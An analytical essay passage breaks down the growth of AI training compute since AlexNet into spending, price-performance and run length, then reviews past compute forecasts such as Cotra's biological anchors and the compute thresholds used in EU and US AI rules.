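Some of the guesses affect the split between factors but not the total. If Grok 4 used only half of Colossus 1, spending was half as large but the run must have lasted twice as long, which moves 0.3 orders of magnitude from spending to training time. GPT-4 provides another check, because its inputs don't depend on the same guesses. With $800 million of hardware and 25,000 A100 chips running for 95 days, the growth from AlexNet to GPT-4 is 5.90 orders of magnitude for spending, 0.49 for price-performance and number format, 0.02 for utilisation and 1.24 for training time. Spending again accounts for about three-quarters of the total, which is 7.65.

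Price-performance improved only ninefold in almost 13 years, even with the gain from shorter number formats, which is slower than most studies of GPU prices found. The main reason is that the $1,000 for AlexNet covers only two gaming cards, without the computer they were in, whereas the $7 billion covers data-centre chips and everything that connects them. Adding $1,000 for AlexNet's computer would shift another 0.3 orders of magnitude of the growth from spending to price-performance.

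The growth credited to number format depends partly on how it is defined. The table's number-format row includes only the gain from halving the length of the numbers. Including the H100's whole 15-fold gain from matrix units and 16-bit numbers would raise that row to about 1.2 and make the rest of price-performance slightly negative. A dollar spent on Grok 4's cluster therefore bought less plain 32-bit arithmetic than a dollar spent on AlexNet's cards.

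### Errors in opposite directions

A forecaster who started from AlexNet and used the four-year rate would have expected price-performance to add 3.2 orders of magnitude to training compute, and higher spending and longer training to add nothing. Price-performance actually added less than one order of magnitude, while spending and longer training added eight. The overestimate for price-performance offset part of the underestimate for the other factors, so the forecast was too low by 5.8 orders of magnitude overall.

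The two kinds of error could have cancelled almost completely if the fixed budget had been different. With AlexNet's training time and the four-year rate unchanged, a budget of $1 million gives 7 × 10^23 FLOP by July 2025, about twice what OpenAI used for GPT-3. A budget of $1 billion, which Sandberg and Bostrom had allowed for their "Manhattan project", gives 7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1.5 times Grok 4's total.

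Nobody made that forecast, and its accuracy would have been largely luck, because its errors would have mostly offset each other. It would have overestimated the gain in price-performance by a factor of about 175, while underestimating spending by a factor of seven and training time by a factor of 15. Still, an assumption that appeared in a note under a table in 2008 would have brought the total to the right order of magnitude. Most of the error in forecasts that assumed a $1,000 or $1 million budget came from the size of the budget, and a more accurate price trend would have made those forecasts worse.

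### Starting from Google's experiment instead

Because AlexNet was so cheap for its time, I repeat the division with Google's 2012 experiment on YouTube images as the starting point. The Epoch AI table lists a July 2012 entry called "Unsupervised High-level Feature Learner" at 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP, which must be Google's network, given its name and date. Google spent about 1,000 times as much as AlexNet's developers for only 1.3 times as much training compute.

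Google's cluster had an estimated peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so it could have performed almost 8 × 10^19 operations in the three days of training. The estimated total used for training was less than 1% of that.

| Factor | Google, 2012 | Grok 4 | Growth | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware spending | $1 million | $7 billion | 7,000 | 3.85 |
| Price-performance, apart from number format | | | 47 | 1.67 |
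| Number format | 32-bit | 16-bit | 2 | 0.30 |
| Utilisation | 0.8% | 35% | 45 | 1.66 |
| Length of run | 3 days | 84 days | 28 | 1.44 |
| **Training compute** | **6.0 × 10^17** | **5.0 × 10^26** | **830 million** | **8.92** |

The total hardly changes, and spending is still the largest single factor, but its share falls from 76% to 43%. The price-performance row is larger partly because it now includes the switch from CPUs to GPUs; AlexNet was already trained on GPUs.

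The utilisation row is the least reliable. Utilisation is calculated by dividing the estimated operations by the assumed speed and time, so errors in any of the three affect it. A utilisation of 0.8% is low even for a cluster that spent much of its time on communication. If the network took ten times as many operations to train as the table states, utilisation was 8%, and both its contribution and the total growth shrink by one order of magnitude. Spending would then account for almost half of the growth.

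Data on many models agree better with the division that starts from Google's experiment than with the one that starts from AlexNet. The amortised cost that Cottier and colleagues measured rises with both the price of a cluster and the time a run occupies it, so it should be compared with spending and run length combined. Those two factors account for 59% of the growth from Google's experiment and 89% of the growth from AlexNet. Amortised cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, which accounts for 61% of the growth in training compute if compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, the frontier rate since 2018.

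### Chips, speed and time since 2018

The evidence is better for recent years because developers have described more of their hardware. Epoch AI fitted separate trends for frontier models since 2018 and found that the number of chips in a run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the speed of each chip by 1.41 and the training time by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for 41% of the combined growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%.

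Multiplying the three rates gives growth by a factor of 3.6 a year, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly. The figures differ because the database lacks different details for different models. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures, the product of those figures grew by a factor of 4.3 a year. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10% a year, but only 22 models had an estimate, and the confidence interval includes zero growth.

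Epoch AI's division leaves out spending, so its categories don't match those in the tables above. A faster chip usually costs more. If a developer replaces each chip with one that is twice as fast and twice as expensive, the gain counts as chip speed in Epoch AI's division but as spending in the tables.

The contribution of chip speed also depends on the starting year. Epoch AI found that chip speed grew by a factor of 1.6 a year when measured from 2017, and 1.4 when measured from 2018. When it looked at the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest, the increase in the number of chips accounted for nearly half of the growth in training compute.

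### Undisclosed runs and uncertain estimates

Many of the recent compute figures are estimates. When a developer doesn't publish enough to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI sometimes infers it from the model's benchmark scores. This is a reasonable way to guess which models are large, but it would be circular to use such an estimate as evidence that more compute produces higher scores.

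Epoch AI's "confident" estimates of training compute should be within a factor of three of the true value, "likely" ones within a factor of ten and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Estimates have changed even for well-known models. An older version of the database, *Compute-intensive models*, listed Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a third higher than the current figure.

Errors of this size barely change the estimated growth rate since 2012. If Grok 4 took three times as much compute as estimated, or a third as much, the average doubling time since AlexNet would be 4.9 or 5.4 months instead of 5.1. The errors matter much more over a single year. When compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of three equals about eight months of growth, so the apparent slowdown in 2026 is hard to confirm.

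Some revisions have been far larger. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. In Epoch AI's current table, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much. AlphaGo Zero spent most of its compute playing games to generate training data, and the two estimates may differ in whether they count those games. Epoch AI's 2024 update excluded AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master as outliers. Including them lowered the estimated growth since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times per year.

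### Which models count

Epoch AI includes a model in its main dataset if it is notable, for example because it set a record on a benchmark, attracted more than 1,000 citations or had many users. In 2025, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them qualified. The dataset also lacks companies' unreleased models, and the models they do release appear some time after training.

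The selection probably affects the average more than the largest models, because a small model is included only if it did something remarkable, while the largest tend to attract attention whatever they achieve. Notable models released in the same month can also differ in training compute by a factor of more than 100. For July 2025, the table lists Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 3 × 10^24. The fitted trend explains 60% of the variation in the logarithm of training compute, and it describes the compute used for a typical notable model, not the most that the richest developer could use.

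The growth rate between individual record runs depends on which run is the starting point. Training compute grew by a factor of 5.1 a year from AlexNet to Grok 4, but by only 3.9 a year if the starting point is the December 2014 language model that used 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP. Even at the lower rate, compute doubled about every six months, more than three times as fast as it had until 2010.

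## What later compute forecasts corrected and what they missed

Forecasts from 2013 to 2015 underestimated training compute, but extrapolating the trend reported in 2018 would have overestimated it. That year, OpenAI's "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth a year. If that trend had continued from AlexNet until July 2025, the largest run would have used about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, some 40,000 times as much as Grok 4.

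OpenAI did not forecast that far ahead. It thought the trend could last several more years, because startups were designing AI chips and researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel. Spending also seemed to have room to grow, since the hardware for the largest runs had cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. But OpenAI expected cost to limit the number of chips eventually.

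### When the trend would become unaffordable

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how soon that would happen:

1. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
2. The largest experiment so far, AlphaGo Zero, had probably cost DeepMind about $10 million, including the work that led up to the final run.
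3. The US government might pay 1% of GDP for one experiment, or $200 billion, since it had once spent about that share on the Manhattan Project. A company might pay $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google.
4. At that pace, the cost would pass the company's limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government's in five or six. If new chips made computation a further thousand times cheaper, the trend could last another three or four years.

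The budget matters much less here than it did in the older forecasts. When costs rise tenfold in little more than a year, a developer with ten times the money can keep up with the trend for only about one more year. (Carey's formula confuses years per tenfold increase with tenfold increases per year, but both are so close to one that the error is under 10%.) Carey presented these times as upper bounds, since companies might lose interest earlier. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had just told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years, longer than Carey thought companies could afford.

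Carey also calculated when the trend would pass certain milestones. One was the compute needed to simulate a brain through 18 years of childhood, about 6 × 10^26 FLOP based on the median of the brain-speed estimates AI Impacts had collected. If the trend held, the largest experiment would reach that total within 3.5 years, around the end of 2021. In fact, Grok 4 came close in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra passed it in 2026.

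By 2021 the trend had clearly broken. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov counted about ten doublings of training compute between 2015 and 2018 but less than one between 2018 and 2021. A training run on the old trend line would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $200 million to $1.5 billion.

The estimates behind this argument were uncertain, as the discussion under Lyzhov's post shows. Three estimates of the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, spanned a factor of 40. The earliest was 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have put AlphaStar roughly on the trend. Lyzhov thought this came from misreading a DeepMind blog post and arrived at 2 × 10^23. Another reader then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused Google's chips with the boards that hold them, and put the figure at 6 × 10^22.

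OpenAI's trend depended heavily on AlphaGo Zero, which it estimated had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. The figure in Epoch AI's current table implies an increase of only about 1,400-fold. That is a doubling time of just under six months, close to what Sevilla and colleagues found using many more models. OpenAI was right that growth in compute had changed around 2012, but its estimated rate was too high even for the years it covered.

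### Cotra lets the budget grow

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra started from the brain, as Moravec and Kurzweil had, but estimated the compute needed to train such an AI rather than the speed needed to run it. Nobody knows what the equivalent of training a brain is, so she used six different answers, or anchors, which Epoch AI sets out in a guide to the report:

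| Anchor | What it is based on | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, learning from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
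| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, learning from weeks to decades at a time | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The other 10% covered the possibility that all six were far too low. The "horizon" is the amount of experience needed to tell whether an adjustment to the network has helped. Cotra considered it the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

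Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. By Lyzhov's figures, GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million, so spending would have to grow by a factor of 2.4 to 2.9 a year to reach $1 billion in five years.

In a forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in earlier contests) expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost only $35 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released five months later, cost slightly more than that to train, even when the cost of the hardware is amortised.

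Cotra's forecast of physical compute missed by only about a quarter, while the forecasts of 2015 had missed by several orders of magnitude. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so that $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and renting the hardware for it would have cost $600 million to $1.2 billion. The figures for Grok 4 are rough, and the forecast's accuracy was probably partly luck.

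### Davidson's wake-up

Cotra's budget grew on a fixed schedule, regardless of what AI could do at the time. In a 2023 model, Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, made spending depend on results. As Scott Alexander explains on the blog Astral Codex Ten, only a few risk-tolerant investors pay for large training runs at first. Much more money becomes available after a "wakeup", when everybody realises that AI is a big deal. AI also starts to speed up AI research, which brings the next improvement sooner.

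Davidson placed the wake-up at the point where AI could do about 6% of all economic tasks, weighted by their value. Until then, the share of the world's chips that developers used for training would grow by about 55% a year, and afterwards it would more than double each year. Sandberg's 2014 model had no such link between results and budgets.

In practice, spending did respond to results, but less abruptly. The amortised cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, long before AI could do 6% of economic tasks. The closest thing to a wake-up was the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. A model with one threshold can't capture both the steady early growth and the later surge very well.

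### The term that Cotra researched least

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that by early 2026 this looked late to most AI forecasters. He attributes the forecast's twenty-year error, despite its good assumptions, to algorithmic progress.

Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less computation. Epoch AI defines it by asking how much training compute a model needs to reach a given level of capability before and after an innovation. If a better method cuts the requirement to a third, the gain is a factor of three. Multiplying a run's training compute by the accumulated gain gives its effective compute:

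**effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference year**

Whether Grok 4's training run exceeded Cotra's lifetime anchor depends on how fast methods have improved since 2020. The run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If methods improved by a factor of 1.3 a year, that would be equivalent to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 methods, well short of the anchor. If they improved by a factor of three a year, it would be equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP, ten times the anchor.

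Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, which means efficiency would improve by a factor of roughly 1.3 a year. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this and had spent less time on it than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019 and stopped each one when it matched AlexNet's original accuracy. The 2019 network needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months.

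Cotra then deliberately slowed this rate for two reasons. The researchers who designed those networks could test every idea directly on image recognition, but nobody could test ideas on a transformative AI that did not exist yet. Such an AI might also need progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement. These reasons were sensible, but the adjustment made the forecast worse. A halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7 times a year. If the true gain is three times a year, the adjustment accounts for just under a third of her error on a logarithmic scale, and the evidence she started from accounts for the rest.

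Alexander thinks the study measured the wrong kind of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less compute. Later work found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten, depending on the difficulty of the task.

### The Crox comparison

John Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements in 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, both forecasts came close on spending and the price of computation but left out the growing length of training runs. They also assumed that algorithmic progress would multiply effective compute by about 1.3 a year, while the measured factor was 3.0. Combined with growth in physical compute by a factor of 3.6 a year, this meant that effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year.

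Cotra's forecast left out the length of training runs, but this omission was less serious because her spending figure already covered it. She forecast the cost of a training run rather than the purchase price of a cluster, and a longer run costs more.

Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. This is probably a slip, since 3.6 is also the measured growth in physical compute alone. Cotra's rates after 2025 multiply to about 2.4 (1.41 for spending, 1.32 for price and 1.3 for algorithms), and Crox put the figure in Davidson's model at about 2.5. The lower figure also fits Cotra's forecast date. On her middle estimates, the gap between GPT-3 and transformative AI was about 12 orders of magnitude. Growth by a factor of 2.4 a year closes that gap in 31 years, which gives 2051, close to her median. A factor of 3.6 would close it in 22 years,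 and 10.7 in 12. The mismatch was therefore larger than Alexander's comparison suggests.

With the new measurements, Crox's version of Davidson's model gives full automation of the economy around 2030 instead of around 2040. Faster growth in compute and algorithms alone moves the date only to late 2034. The rest comes from cutting the estimate of the compute required from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which Crox did because AI could already do a few per cent of AI research tasks. That cut is much more debatable because the percentage is a guess.

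The threefold rate isn't settled either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 review, lists three similar estimates for language models. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, Dario Amodei guessed that it fell about fourfold a year, and a study by Gundlach and colleagues found about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a much faster fall, by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. It looks only at the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

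These estimates cover different things. The rate of 16 to 60 describes how much less compute a developer needs to match a level that somebody has already reached, and it includes training after the main run. The usual threefold rate comes from data for 2012 to 2023 and mostly ignores that later training. Part of what people call algorithmic progress is better data, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its estimate that models become three times cheaper to develop each year. Some innovations also help large models much more than small ones, so the measured gain depends on model size. FLOP can be counted, but effective compute depends on an estimate of algorithmic progress that could be wrong by a large factor after only a few years.

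### Can biology set the target?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected Cotra's method in 2021. He argued that the compute needed for human-level AI depends on how much people know about building it, and so can't be inferred from the brain. Researchers who understood intelligence perfectly might need less computation than a brain uses, while those who understood little might need vastly more. Likewise, no one would predict the electricity consumption of the first human-level AI from the brain's power use of about 20 watts. His cautionary example was Moravec, who had predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

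Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra allowed for too little algorithmic progress, and this part of his critique has held up best. He pointed out that at the rate Cotra assumed, 2006 methods could have matched the AlphaGo of 2016 with only 8 to 16 times as much computation, which he found absurd. If methods had instead improved threefold each year, the factor over those ten years would be about 59,000. Even that may be too low, since nobody in 2006 knew how to train networks with as many layers as AlphaGo's.

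In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued that most of the critique targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. She had asked when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous network with the methods of 2020, and used the answer to inform a broader judgement about dates. She had not claimed that they would build it that way. On his own site, Cold Takes, he stressed conclusions that need fewer assumptions. Models would soon be comparable in size to the human brain, and even very demanding amounts of compute would probably become affordable within the century.

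The disagreement is mostly about whether Cotra's figure works as a rough upper limit. If training a huge network would succeed given enough compute, the real date should be no later than when that compute becomes affordable, and a better method would only bring it forward. Yudkowsky doubted the premise because he suspected that networks like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however much compute went into them. In that case, Cotra's figure would not be an upper limit.

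That doubt looks wrong so far, since developers have kept getting better models out of more or less the same approach. Astral Codex Ten notes that no new paradigm had replaced it by February 2026. But Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late, because either deep learning would pay off early or researchers would find something better before 2050. Alexander gives him credit for this, since deep learning does seem to be paying off early.

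Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, which changes the forecast date by 34 years at Cotra's growth rate but by less than 13 years if compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year. Alexander adds that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the middle one barely changes the result. This doesn't show that a brain is the right thing to measure, but it does mean that a forecaster who gets the growth rate right can be quite wrong about the brain without missing the date by much.

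### One parameter can carry the model

The blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that Cotra's model, despite its detail, mainly assumed that Moore's law would continue. If computation gets cheaper indefinitely, developers can eventually afford any amount, even enough to repeat evolution. He added in passing that the figure for algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers.

Alexander thinks the main complaint proves little. Every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth, and using the model to calculate a date from them was still useful. But Nostalgebraist was right that a complicated calculation can depend on one or two numbers, and the number he mentioned in passing mattered most and was the model's biggest error.

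People close to the debate missed this. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander summarised the reply to Yudkowsky as saying that the model "isn't very sensitive" to the term for algorithmic progress. Four years later he blamed most of the error on that term. The mistake may have arisen because Cotra capped the total gain from better algorithms, at a level that differed between anchors. With a low cap, raising the yearly rate of progress has a limited effect, so anyone who tested only the rate could have concluded that it mattered little.

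### Power, chips, data and latency

Carey had asked when the money would run out. More recent forecasts also ask what the money can physically buy. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would take the largest run to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | What might be available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
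|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the delay as data passes through the layers of a network and between chips. It limits how much extra chips can speed up a training run.

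Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts. A 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or some 6 gigawatts. A single site was unlikely to have that much, but a company could reach it by spreading the work over several sites.

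The ranges are wide. The range for power across several sites is hundredfold, which equals more than three years of growth at a fourfold annual rate. The ranges are also estimates of what is feasible, and Epoch AI left open whether anyone would want to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

By late 2026, the projection was still roughly on course. Fourfold annual growth from Llama 3.1 would give about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in autumn 2026, and OpenAI used just under 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra. Amazon's New Carlisle site had already passed 1 gigawatt, the bottom of the range projected for a single site in 2030. Chip supply was growing quickly too. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings. In all of 2024, the chip maker TSMC had produced only 1 million to 2 million H100s.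 But reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 would still take another 200-fold increase.

### Longer waits between investments

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth would slow even if none of these limits was absolute. Investors don't know what a much larger model will earn, so they prefer to expand in steps and see how each one pays before committing to the next. The steps take longer as they get bigger:

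| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Pay for a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was expanding it by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it until about 2035.

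This effect may be smaller than Epoch AI estimated. xAI built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one or two years is more typical. A developer can apply for permits before it has the money, and better tests of AI's economic value would let investors commit without waiting for sales. Epoch AI conceded that the delay might be only half as large as it thought, but was confident about the direction of the effect.

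The first year of evidence doesn't show a slowdown in investment. By November 2026, Epoch AI found that spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Growth in the compute used for training runs may have slowed, however. Epoch AI had thought it could continue at fivefold a year for another year or two, as companies gave a larger share of their chips to training, but the compute used in the largest run with a published estimate only doubled between Grok 4 in July 2025 and GPT-6 Astra. If there were no bigger secret runs, companies had the chips and chose to use them for other things, which no analysis of construction times would have predicted. One year is still too short to test an argument about waits of up to five years.

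### What a forecaster can do differently

Forecasting each factor separately helps, even when a single trend line fits past data well. OpenAI's 3.4-month trend gave no indication of when it would end. To estimate that, Carey had to split the trend into the cost of an experiment, the price of computation and the largest budget someone might have. Separate factors also make a forecast easier to correct. Crox could replace Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress and keep the rest of the calculation. When a forecast extrapolates only the total, opposite errors in two factors can cancel out and go unnoticed.

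Forecasts need a rule that connects spending to what AI earns, and Davidson's wake-up was a first attempt. A more gradual version might base each year's budget on the previous year's revenue and investors' expectations. The rule also has to allow spending to fall as well as rise. Anthropic's compute spending has risen so fast because customers and investors kept paying, and it could stop rising just as quickly if they stopped.

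Forecasts should express growth rates as probability distributions, as they already did with brain estimates. Cotra spread the compute requirement over many orders of magnitude but used single values for how fast prices would halve and algorithms would improve. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed this out two years after her report and concluded that her model was overconfident. The model gave transformative AI only about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030. If she had allowed for a modest chance of growth near tenfold a year, early dates would have looked much more likely.

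Distributions don't show which input matters most, so a forecaster also has to change the inputs one at a time. With the same gap of 12 orders of magnitude and no ceilings, raising algorithmic progress from a factor of 1.3 a year to a factor of 3 brings the date forward by 15 years. Lowering the compute requirement a thousandfold brings it forward by eight. Raising the growth in spending from a factor of 1.41 a year to 2.4 appears to bring it forward by almost 12, but spending could not grow that fast for long, because from $1 billion it would reach 1% of US GDP in under seven years. Cotra gave readers a tool for trying such changes, and they could have used it to find within minutes that algorithmic progress, the part she had researched least, could move the date the most.

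The last precaution is to keep checking which hardware developers buy. Forecasters in 2013 followed CPU prices while neural-network researchers were buying graphics cards, and forecasters could make the same mistake when something replaces today's chips. Counting the right chips can also mislead if newer models are faster. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, but their combined computing power doubled because Google had moved to a faster model.

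## What the error means for rules based on computing power

Moravec and Kurzweil expected the hardware for human-level AI to cost about $1,000 by the 2020s. Had they been right, a government that wanted to oversee AI through its hardware would have had to watch hundreds of millions of home computers. More likely, it would have tried to control software instead, which people can copy for free.

Training compute grew mostly because a few companies spent billions of dollars on specialised chips and put them in buildings that are among the most power-intensive in the world. Inspectors can find those buildings, and a regulator can keep a short list of who owns them. The spending that the forecasters left out therefore makes advanced AI training visible enough to regulate, at least for now.

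### The case for compute governance

Compute governance means using computing hardware, or records of its use, to monitor or restrict AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared computing power with the other things a developer needs, mainly data, algorithms and skilled people. They found four advantages:

- Large clusters are easy to detect. One with 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and by one estimate only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.
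- The owner of a chip can shut other people out. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the US government discovered in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method.
- Regulators can count chips and look up their speed. They have no comparable way to measure talent.
- Few companies make the chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most advanced AI chips, and it relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

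A government could use these advantages to see who is training large models, direct computing power towards useful projects, or stop a dangerous training run. Possible measures include reports by cloud providers, an international register of chips, and hardware that limits how many chips can work together. The 19 researchers disagreed about which of these would be desirable, and warned that such measures could expose private data and concentrate power. They also recommended exempting small-scale computing, but if hardware as powerful as the brain cost $1,000, that exemption would cover all the systems that mattered.

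The argument is stronger for training a model than for running one. Running a single copy of a trained model takes relatively little computing power, and a thief can take the model away on a disk, so Sastry and colleagues want regulators to start before the model exists. Even then, finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, so the regulator still depends on reports from the owner.

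Ownership of AI hardware has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Laws with a compute threshold

Several governments have used compute thresholds to decide which AI models need special attention. Extra duties apply to models trained with more compute than the threshold.

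| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | 10^26 | Published safety information, incident reports | Took effect January 2026 |
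| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Signed December 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 | Licences to export model weights | Issued January 2025, mostly rescinded November 2026 |

The EU's threshold is the lowest of the general ones and has the most serious consequences. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the developer can try to show that its model doesn't pose such a risk. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as risky because of its abilities or its number of users. For the models behind AI agents, the Commission says autonomy and the use of tools "can be decisive".

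Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can now demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect.

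President Trump revoked the executive order about a month before xAI released the first model known to exceed the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations, but that figure remains in state law.

These laws differ on which computation to count. The EU's guidance includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and the computation used to generate synthetic data. California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because scaling laws describe that run and fine-tuning usually adds about 1% more computation. That was a reasonable simplification in 2024, but it became riskier as developers used more computation after the main run to teach models to reason.

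The EU threshold counts only floating-point operations, while the US order also counted operations on whole numbers. None of the thresholds distinguishes a 32-bit operation from a much faster 4-bit one.

### More models cross the line

A fixed threshold covers more models each year. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler named four models above 10^25 FLOP and thought there might be a handful more. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33, from 12 developers, and could not rule out another 22. Some of the increase came from better estimates, since several of the 33 were already on sale in July 2024. But 10^25 FLOP, which at first described only the most advanced models, had also become an ordinary amount of training compute for a large company's model.

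These totals are now small relative to the capacity of the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the capacity of Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. If a single training run could use all of it at 35% utilisation, it would pass the EU's threshold in about five and a half hours and California's in just over two days.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP. It estimated the compute of the largest run in each future year, then assumed that other models would be spread out below it as they had been since 2010:

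| Start of year | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP, central projection |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 |
| 2027 | About 30 |
| 2028 | 80 |
| 2030 | 235 |

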